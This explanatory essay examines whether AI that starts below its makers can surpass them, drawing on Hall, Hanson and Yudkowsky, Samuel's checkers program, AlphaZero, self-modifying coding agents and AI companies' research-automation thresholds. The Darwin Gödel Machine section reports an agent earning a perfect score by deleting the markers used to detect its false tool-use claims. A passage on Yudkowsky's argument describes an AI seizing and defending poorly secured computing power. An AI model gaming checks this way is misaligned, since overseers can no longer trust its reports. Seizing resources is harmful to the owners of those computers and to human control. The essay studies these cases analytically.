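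Good's argument requires comparing the machine with its creators as a group. If thousands of people designed a machine and none of them could have done so alone, the machine has to be better at design than the whole group, not just its best member, before it can improve on their work.

### Hall's community of machines

J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, thought that even self-improvement without limit might require a community. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called "universality", at which a program can go on improving itself indefinitely. If people can build an AI equal to a human, that AI could build another like itself, but he saw no logical reason why either could improve without limit. T requires only continuing improvement, so universality is a more demanding condition.

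Decades of experience counted against universality. Many AI researchers had tried to write programs that improve themselves, but the programs had stalled at a low level. The best known, AM and Eurisko by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, worked well at first and then stopped producing new ideas. Chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and people do not experience runaway self-improvement either. Another argument is that anything that learns quickly must have strong built-in assumptions, called an inductive bias, which limit what it can learn.

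Hall found one opposing argument more convincing than these. Slow access to long-term memory, limited capacity, ageing and death hold back an individual scientist but not the scientific community. Individuals often can't abandon the wrong assumptions they started from, while a community can try many and eventually find some that fit. Science has gone through repeated paradigm changes with no apparent upper limit. Hall concluded that science is already an example of universality, and that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the scientific community.

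He suggested that the average person may be just below universality. As evidence, he said that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he said was consistent with roughly 1% of people becoming scientists or engineers. The match is loose, since only about 0.4% of people score above 140 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. He also noted that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, only skills that correlate with it.

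Speed alone might not make up the difference. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run it a thousand times as fast. The AI could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He wondered whether such a machine with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially, though even a brilliant machine might become fixed in its habits.

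He concluded that unlimited self-improvement can begin only once there is a community of human-level AIs with the ability of research scientists. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than some writers feared. He estimated that an AI with the ability of one ordinary person would have needed one of the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers in 2007, so a community of them was not feasible then.

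If Hall is right, the person who replied in 2013 set the standard too low by choosing the average computer scientist, because an AGI that matched this person might get stuck the way a lone researcher does. It would need colleagues, and copies of itself could fill that role if they became different enough from one another, perhaps by training on different problems or working with people.

The historical evidence doesn't show that a community is necessary, because no person has had a mind large or long-lived enough to test whether a single mind would be enough. Hall acknowledged that there might be a more elegant mechanism than a community of human-scale intellects. His forecast that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers" also now looks wrong, since programming was among the first skilled jobs in which language models became widely useful.

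### One project against the rest of the world

Even a project with its own community of machines has competitors, suppliers and customers who are improving things too. Robin Hanson centred his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on this point, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps nearly all of them to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

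His historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse, a working hypertext system and early video conferencing, and demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. The team understood the technology years before most of its competitors and wanted to use it in its own work. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

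Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a single AI or a small team of AIs would be an exception. Engelbart's engineers may well have been better at designing these tools than anyone else alive, but they were competing with the combined output of everyone else. In a later review of *Superintelligence*, Hanson again doubted that a single project could quickly match the world's capacity.

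Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked sufficient "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work or changes its own structure. He thought recursivity and the advantage that builds up from earlier gains explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could produce a better version of itself. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would accumulate more advantage than human teams with tools.

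*Superintelligence 6* illustrates the idea with a numerical example. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees might spend only 0.5% of their working time searching, so the company would save 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvements would come 1.0005 times as fast. A 10% improvement would make employees nearly 10% more productive only if Google's products helped with almost all their work.

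An AI that does research could feed back much more strongly than a search engine, since a 10% improvement would apply to all its work, and this supports Yudkowsky. But the single copy in the earlier example does only 0.2% of the work, so making it 10% better raises the total by 0.02%. Recursivity is how much the AI benefits from its own improvement, whereas Hanson's objection is about its share of the total work. Yudkowsky's argument requires that share to be large too, which it might be if copies are cheap or if one of them makes discoveries that thousands of people could not.

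Bostrom thought the large share might come from the researchers and money that a system's promise would attract once it reached the human baseline. It might also come from a large "overhang" of unused resources. For instance, enough hardware might already exist to run vast numbers of copies of the system, and a machine that could suddenly read with human understanding might absorb the contents of the Library of Congress within weeks.

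The reading group's discussion includes good objections to this. Developers have every reason to use cheap hardware and the text of the internet while a system is still below human level, so little of either may be left to add once it reaches that level. Language models are an example, since developers train them on huge amounts of online text from the start. More money may also help less than Bostrom expects. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply in the early 1980s, but the post reports surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress. Finally, ordinary projects grow all the time without coming to rival the world as a source of their own inputs, so attracting a great deal of effort doesn't guarantee that a project will.

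Some of the effort Bostrom predicts would also delay crossover. New engineers on the project add to the outside contribution, and so do suppliers who design better chips for it. A project that refused outside help would cross over sooner but might improve more slowly. UberTool's secrecy could slow its progress in this way, because the company gives up the small insights other people would have contributed.

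Information also leaks to competitors. Hanson argued that early adopters of farming and industry were less dominant than those of some earlier innovations, mainly because competitors could copy farming and industry more easily. If the same is true of AI, rivals will improve along with the leading system and may keep its share of the world's research small even as its capability grows rapidly. Yudkowsky expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists. He also pointed out that a single AI might seize all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs. To do this, it would only have to be better at breaking into computers than their owners were at protecting them, and it would not have to contribute more to research than the rest of the world.

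## Systems that started below their makers

The claim in the 2013 thread was that an AGI that started out weaker than its creators would never surpass them if they kept improving. Nobody can test this on an AGI yet, but several programs built for one task started far below the people who wrote them, and their later performance is on record.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer, started writing a program for checkers (draughts in Britain) in the late 1940s, for a computer that did not exist. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled that his university was short of money for the machine, and that he hoped to raise some by beating the winner of a world championship match in a neighbouring town the next spring. "How naive can one be?" he wrote of the plan. He moved to IBM, where in 1955 he finished a version that could learn. At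 times he had the test floor's computers to himself from 11 at night until 7 in the morning.

Samuel's checkers program looked at least three moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of measurements, such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described two ways for such a program to improve.

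One method was rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their scores. If a three-move search ended at a stored position, that position's score already reflected a search three moves deeper, so the program in effect searched six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it opened well but played the middle of the game badly, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He thought it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly.

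In the other method, which he called generalization, the program changed its own weights. It played as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha compared the score it had first given a position with the score it got one move later by searching ahead. If the first was +4 and the second +7, the first had been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the measurements that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. Alpha used 16 measurements at a time from a list of 38, and regularly replaced the one that predicted least.

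A program can learn to play better than its teacher because searching ahead gives a better judgement of a position than the weights alone can. Samuel's checkers program could therefore learn from a slightly stronger version of itself, without needing Samuel to be the stronger player.

In the first 28 games, Alpha improved from extremely poor play to a level that fairly good amateurs called "tricky but beatable", and then to better than average. In a second series, using a more stable method, it won 18 games against Beta, lost 4 and drew 6.

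Samuel wrote in the abstract of his 1959 paper that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who programmed it. The detailed results in the paper concern other opponents, so the abstract is the main evidence that the program had surpassed him by then. The claim is easy to believe, since Samuel described the programmer as "not a very good checker player" eight years later in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*.

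The program was less successful against strong players. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook. Schaeffer found that Nealey had no tournament results to support IBM's description. He also found that Nealey turned a drawn position into a losing one on his sixteenth move, and that the program later made a blunder that would have let Nealey draw.

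| Opponent | Date | Result for the program | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nealey, one game | 1962 | Won | University of Alberta |
| Nealey, six games by post | The following year | Lost one, drew five | University of Alberta |
| Walter Hellman, world champion | 1965 | Lost four by post, drew one hurried game in person | Samuel |
| Hellman and his challenger Derek Oldbury | 1966 | Lost all eight | University of Alberta |
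| K. D. Hanson, Pacific Coast champion | By 1967 | Lost twice | Samuel |

The two accounts of the games against Hellman may describe one event or two, but in both the program was far weaker than he was. It was superhuman by the creator-relative standard and by a fixed standard set at the average person, but far from superhuman by a standard set at the best human player. A program first held the human world title in 1994, 28 years after the 1966 games. Chinook took the title that year when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew for health reasons after six draws.

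Samuel's program needed people's help to make that progress. Samuel reported that generalization improved play quickly and then reached a plateau, because the program could only reweight measurements that people had thought of. The experts he consulted couldn't put most of their knowledge into words, and he had found no good way to make the program invent measurements. The improvements he described in 1967, such as better rules for ignoring hopeless lines of play, came from him and other people. He would have liked the computer to do this work, but wrote that "no practical way of doing this has yet been devised".

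So the program had passed its creator's level, C, at checkers but was still below the self-improvement threshold, T. This combination, which looked odd in the abstract, arises because Samuel had two relevant skills, playing checkers and designing programs that play it, and the program overtook him only at playing.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The program soon became evidence in a dispute about whether machines can exceed their designers. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that only what someone has put into a machine can come out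 of it.

Checkers was his main example. He wrote that learning programs showed "a marked superiority" to their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played them found their tactics and strategy original. He conceded that the programs were clumsy at finishing a won game, but concluded from their success that they escaped the completely effective control of the man who made them.

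His argument about control depends more on speed than on intelligence. Even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to act. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. A machine could therefore be beyond its makers' control even if it is less intelligent than they are. Neither commenter in the 2013 thread considered this possibility.

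Samuel answered in the same journal in September. In the extract that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints, he insists that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied, and that it produces only what was put into it unless it malfunctions.

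Samuel's own paper suggests that the last point needs qualifying. He had told the program which measurements might matter, but their correct signs and weights were, in his words, "unknown and unspecified", and the program found them. He had put in a method for finding them. If that counts as putting in the answer, then "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of any learning machine and does not limit how well it can play.

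Samuel was right that a machine's purpose comes from people. His program played to gain pieces because he had fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage. With the opposite sign, he noted, it would have learned to get better at give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. But Wiener's warning applies even to machines without a will. His examples include a bottle factory that follows its instruction to maximise output and bankrupts its owner, and a military machine, trained on war games, that wins on points and sacrifices national survival. In both, the harm comes from people stating their purpose badly to a machine they can't stop in time.

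Neither Wiener nor Samuel changed his mind. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener compared the inventor of a game-playing machine with the God of the Book of Job, who seems to be playing against the Devil, one of his own creatures. Wiener asked whether a creator can play a "significant game" against a creature that gets all its powers from him. He thought that a limited creator could, and might lose. After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and said that Wiener's followers were blaming computers for human failings.

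Samuel also stated a version of the creator-relative standard. In a 1962 passage that he quoted again in his 1983 talk, he wrote that existing computers could probably outperform people at most mental work if people were clever enough to write the programs. He called it a paradox that, to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". The paradox goes away if designing a checkers player and playing checkers are treated as separate skills, because Samuel had to be better than his program only at the first, and he was.

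### AlphaZero

Samuel had supplied the list of measurements, and that list limited how well his program could play. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, had no such list. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave it only the rules of each game, as they describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. It began by playing at random, so it was weaker than any beginner and certainly weaker than its makers. One of them, Demis Hassabis, had been a chess master at 13.

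AlphaZero's neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these to explore about 800 continuations before each move, and it usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its estimate came closer to the actual result. The next search used the improved network and chose better moves. Samuel's program had also learned from its own search, but AlphaZero's network could learn its own ways of evaluating a position.

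| Game | Program it had to beat | Training time before AlphaZero passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 2 hours |
| Go | The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 30 hours |

The finished AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Matches against people were no longer needed to show superhuman play, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one in 2016.

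The short training times owe a lot to hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games, including about 44 million games of chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The makers could not practise this way, so their own level at chess and Go did not change during training.

AlphaZero surpassed both its makers and the best human players in the world in one training run, so it counts as superhuman by both standards. Its position relative to T is the same as that of Samuel's program. People chose its network structure, search, training rule and hardware, and AlphaZero could not change any of them. It could only choose moves in a game. Training improved its chess without improving its ability to design chess programs.

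Machines can take over part of the design as well. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) let a system learn the training rule from the experience of many agents in many environments. The rule it found did better on a standard set of Atari video games than rules researchers had written by hand. People wrote the procedure that searched for the rule, so the fixed part had moved up a level. Wiener had expected something like this in 1960. He thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, though that level might keep shifting upwards.

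### Whether people caught up

In the 2013 argument, creators stay ahead by improving themselves. Professional Go players had strong reasons to do the same after 2016, and from 2017 they could study with programs much stronger than themselves.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they had a superhuman program estimate the chance of winning after the player's choice and after the program's own choice. A smaller difference meant a better decision. Decision quality had been fairly level for decades and rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more likely to be good than earlier ones had been.

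The results show that professionals learned from machines, but they leave open how large a gap remains. The study scores players against the program's own choices, so players can approach the program but can hardly surpass it, and a player who has memorised its favourite openings scores well without understanding them. Games are better evidence of the gap's size. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a handicap of two stones, a large advantage between professionals, and still won.

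Chess players have shown that people can also learn ideas that exist only inside a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that influenced its play but were rare in human games. They kept those that a weaker network could learn from examples, because a person might be able to learn them too. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles, though with four people and no comparison group, some of the gain may be practice. Even if the concepts account for all of it, the players were learning from a finished program, years after it had discovered those concepts in a matter of hours.

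Chess ratings don't show how much human players have improved overall, because a player's Elo rating depends on results against contemporaries, not on a fixed standard. If everybody improves equally, nobody's rating rises. Today's grandmasters may well play better than those of 2014, even though nobody beat Magnus Carlsen's 2014 record of 2882 in the following ten years.

Humans have had their best successes against strong Go programs by using a trick that another program found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. Their program played Go badly in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders that an amateur would avoid. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it unaided to beat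 top programs. Later attempts to train the weakness away have only partly worked. People who are weaker than an AI overall can evidently still defeat it in some situations, if they have the time and access to look for its weaknesses.

#### Teams of people and engines

A chess player assisted by an engine is a better match for the enhanced creators discussed in the thread. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine. In a 2005 open event, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were better at judging which positions to examine more deeply and which engine to trust. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still cited chess as a field where teams of humans and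 engines had been very successful. *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (Kelly, 2014) reported that in a championship that year such teams had won 53 games and engines on their own had won 42.

That advantage has since shrunk and is now hard to detect. Engines have become much stronger, especially since 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions, and a person who overrules one at normal playing speed is far more likely to be wrong than right. Human-engine play survives mainly in correspondence chess, where players may use engines for days on a single move and nearly all top-level games end in draws. Players still choose openings and direct the analysis, which may help a little, but with so few wins or losses, any benefit is difficult to measure.

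Training made people better, but it did not close the gap because the programs improved much faster. Assistance closed the gap only nominally, because a team that copies the engine's every move is as strong as the engine.

### A program that rewrites its own code

The systems described so far all improved at something other than building AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to the case in the thread, because it is a program whose task is programming. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with testing and borrows the rest of its approach from evolution.

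The system is a collection of coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with ordinary software that gives it instructions and tools. A run repeats these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from the collection, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model studies a record of the agent's failures and proposes a change.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
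4. If the new version still works, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the collection.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test made of real bugs in open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. The score on a second test, Polyglot, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had improved their tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to generate several solutions and choose among them, and to keep notes on what they had already tried. The results were worse in a comparison run where the first agent made all the changes, which suggests that agents that were better at programming also made better modifications. This is a small piece of evidence for real recursion, but each run took about two weeks, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison many times.

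The agents rewrote the software around the language model, but the model's weights, which contain nearly all of its ability to program, stayed as the company that trained it had left them. People also fixed the rule for picking agents and the tests used to judge which versions were better. Yampolskiy considers tuning a program's parts only weak self-improvement. He says recursive self-improvement also requires the ability to replace the basic algorithm more than once, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. He describes how a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, might make itself 20% faster on the first pass, 3% faster on the second and soon no faster at all. The Darwin Gödel Machine got much further than that, but with a fixed model its improvement presumably has a limit too.

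The tests were a weak point. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers relied on to detect such claims.

SWE-bench itself also now looks less reliable. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited the checked version of the benchmark in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These flaws weaken the Darwin Gödel Machine's result less than they would weaken a comparison between models, because the same model produced both the 20% and the 50% scores and had seen the same material both times. But better tools may have helped the model use solutions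 it had already seen. Part of the rise may also be due to luck or specialisation, since the system selected agents by their scores on these tasks.

Later systems have refined the method. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they judged each agent by the results of its whole line. Their best agent matched the leading human-designed ones on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The finding also bears on the definition of T, because an agent can do a task well without being good at producing successors that do it better, even when the task is programming. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, had an agent write new tools for itself while it worked. It solved more than 75% of SWE-bench Verified, but a very simple agent with the same model came within a few points, so most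 of the score came from the model, which people had trained.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose and test programs. One of its programs sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve helped build its successor in this one way, while people did almost everything else.

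### How far this carries over to AGI

These cases refute the simple claim that an AI that starts below its makers cannot pass them, since even a program that begins with random moves can do so. They don't refute the more careful claim that an AI cannot pass makers who improve faster than it does. Go professionals come closest to providing a test of that claim, but they improved far more slowly than the AI. A fair test would need people who improved about as fast as AlphaZero, and no such people exist.

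Games also made improvement unusually easy. The rules were exact, the outcome of each game was clear, and AlphaZero could play millions of games without waiting for real-world results. An AGI trying to improve itself would have to judge whether a new design was better at general cognitive work, for which nobody has a reliable test, and training one serious candidate can take months. The trouble with SWE-bench arose even though answers in software are comparatively easy to check.

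Learning from one's own search would carry over most directly. If an AI can get better answers by thinking longer, and can train on those answers, it can learn from examples slightly above its own level, as Samuel's program did. This works in mathematics and programming, where a machine can verify many of the answers. It is much less certain to work for choosing research directions, which is part of how its makers build the next system. AI companies have begun to automate parts of that work. An AGI that was better than its makers at programming but worse at choosing what to try would still depend on them for the next version, much as Samuel's program in 1959 played checkers better than Samuel but depended on him to improve it.

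## AI companies' thresholds tied to a past year, and how they are measured

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the precautions the company intends to take when a model reaches one. All three list the automation of AI research. A threshold for faster research needs a baseline, and each company has at some point used a past year or several past years.

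This answer combines the two standards by comparing AI with its creators as they were at a fixed date. In the notation used so far, the companies set R at roughly the value C had by 2024.

### The reference years and their revisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model reaches the higher one, Critical, when it can recursively improve itself by fully automating AI research. OpenAI would count either of two things as a sign of this: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained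 for several months. For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take only four weeks. OpenAI promises to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's framework measures the speed-up against a specific year but gives no year for the human standard in "superhuman". An agent better than any research scientist of 2024 might still be worse than OpenAI's present scientists working with last year's models. The framework doesn't specify which comparison counts, so a company that wanted to continue development could choose the one that is harder for the agent to pass.

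The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, mentioned no years. Its lower threshold for AI research was a model that could significantly speed up a leading laboratory if widely used there, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) changed this threshold to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The third version, from September 2025, replaced the years with "historical rates" and dropped the factor of two. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April, has the same wording.

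This definition became vaguer in the third version, although Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the most critical threats. "Historical" could mean the years before language models were useful to researchers, or every year up to the last one, in which case the baseline changes each year. The threshold also changed from a model that "could" accelerate research in 2024, to one that "can or has been used" to do so in early 2025, to only one that "has been used" to do so since September 2025. A model that would double the pace of research no longer meets the definition until someone has used it to do so.

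Until March 2025, Anthropic had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could meet by automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. It then split this threshold into two levels. Under version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (quoted in Anthropic 2026). Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

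Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer names the years. It compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and with the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without them over at least three model generations. To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both, and automation has to be a plausible cause of much of the difference.

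| Company | Version that named years | What research had to beat | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Researchers' 2024 baseline (High); 2024 progress at five times the speed (Critical) | Another version in preparation in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Progress in 2020–2024, for example by a factor of two | "Historical rates" since September 2025 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Progress in 2018–2024, by a factor of two | No years in the July 2026 version |

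OpenAI may change the dates in its thresholds. In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). That August, after a security incident involving its models, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version of the framework was coming.

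How much the choice of date matters also depends on what each company has promised, and their promises differ. OpenAI says it will stop development at the Critical threshold. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's commitment at the threshold for automated research is to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap.

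### Why a safety rule would fix the year

A company's research staff might already be 1.5 times as productive as they were in 2024 because of the AI they use. If a new model made them another 20% more productive, they would work at 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times the 2024 level but only 1.2 times their level just before the new model. A rule that required precautions at 1.5 times the baseline would apply if the baseline were 2024, but not if it were the level just before the new model.

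The difference grows if the company keeps releasing models that are each as helpful as this one.

| Model | Gain over staff using the previous model | Productivity, with 2024 at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Already in use | | 1.5 |
| Next | 20% | 1.8 |
| The one after | 20% | 2.2 |
| The one after that | 20% | 2.6 |

If the comparison is with current staff, each of these models has the same modest effect. If a company replaced a model that had tripled its productivity with an equally good one, the new model's measured effect would be zero, even though AI accounted for two-thirds of the output.

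The companies fix dates in other areas for much the same reason. OpenAI judges how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind compares the harm from misuse with a baseline without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If five successive models each made a novice 30% more likely to succeed than the model before, none would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they would multiply the novice's chance of success by 3.7.

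When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can currently do before deciding how to respond. Its own model probably adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company follows it, they can all move to more capable models together without any one of them ever adding much risk.

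The baseline for research could reasonably move as well. OpenAI says it worries that research could accelerate until its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to find and reduce new risks, but oversight can also get faster. If the reviewers in the example became 1.5 times as productive along with everyone else, and the new model helps only the researchers, then the research to be reviewed has grown by a factor of only 1.2 relative to the reviewers' capacity, the same figure as in the comparison with current staff. This argument holds only if oversight has kept up, and Ord expected the speed-up to favour capabilities over safety research. Legislation and public debate are not 1.5 times as fast as in 2024, so for the people who depend on them the increase is closer to 1.8.

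Fixing the year also creates practical problems. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2026 has no 2024 baseline there. Those who were there in 2024 already had chatbots and coding assistants, so their baseline includes some help from AI. The last years of the 2020–2024 and 2018–2024 baselines do too. Anthropic's July wording avoids this by requiring a baseline without significant AI contributions, but somebody has to decide when the contributions became significant. If progress in 2025 was 1.4 times as fast as in 2018–2024, and Anthropic judged that AI had played no significant part in it, the threshold would rise from 2 to 2.8 times the 2018–2024 rate. That may be correct if more computing power caused the speedup, but it would be wrong if AI had contributed more than anyone noticed.

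### Replacing the staff

Each of the three frameworks also has a test of whether AI could take over research entirely, and the comparison is mostly with present staff. In 2025 Google DeepMind set this threshold at a model that could automate the whole process of AI research at a cost competitive with "humans augmented by AI tools". Later that year it changed the test to automating the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

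The result depends heavily on whether the human researchers use AI tools. Suppose a piece of research costs $1,000 if people do it unaided, $400 if they use AI tools, and $700 if the AI does it alone. The AI is cheaper than unaided researchers but much more expensive than researchers who use AI tools, so it would probably not meet Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold. It would easily meet Anthropic's if it did the work equally well.

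A moving baseline is defensible for this purpose because the test is whether a company still needs its current staff, working with their current tools. The AI only has to match the team that uses it, not outperform it, to replace the people on that team.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic explains in a footnote why the confusion over its February wording mattered. If a company ordinarily triples its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, its effective scale grows ninefold. This kind of progress multiplies, so two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, and doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year. An 18-fold increase is twice as large as a ninefold one, but it represents a rate of progress only about a third faster.

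By the same numbers, Google DeepMind's 2024 example was close to Anthropic's current threshold. If algorithms improved at three times their usual pace while computing power grew as before, the year's increase would be 3 × 27, which is also 81. OpenAI's Critical threshold is far higher. To make overall progress five times as fast through algorithms alone, researchers would have to improve them nine times as fast.

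Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they also need computers to run experiments on. If, for illustration, progress rose with the square root of productivity, staff who were 1.8 times as productive as in 2024 would produce progress at only 1.3 times the 2024 rate, and doubling the rate would take a fourfold gain in productivity. OpenAI's High threshold is based on what an assistant does for each researcher, while Anthropic's is based on the pace of progress, so AI could reach the two thresholds years apart even with the same reference date.

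*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, objects that nobody could measure whether a model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another or specify how long "several months" is. The post also calls the threshold too permissive, which is a fair criticism of the speed test, since OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before the test was complete. The indicator that is supposed to come earlier, a superhuman research scientist, isn't tied to a year.

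### METR's time horizon

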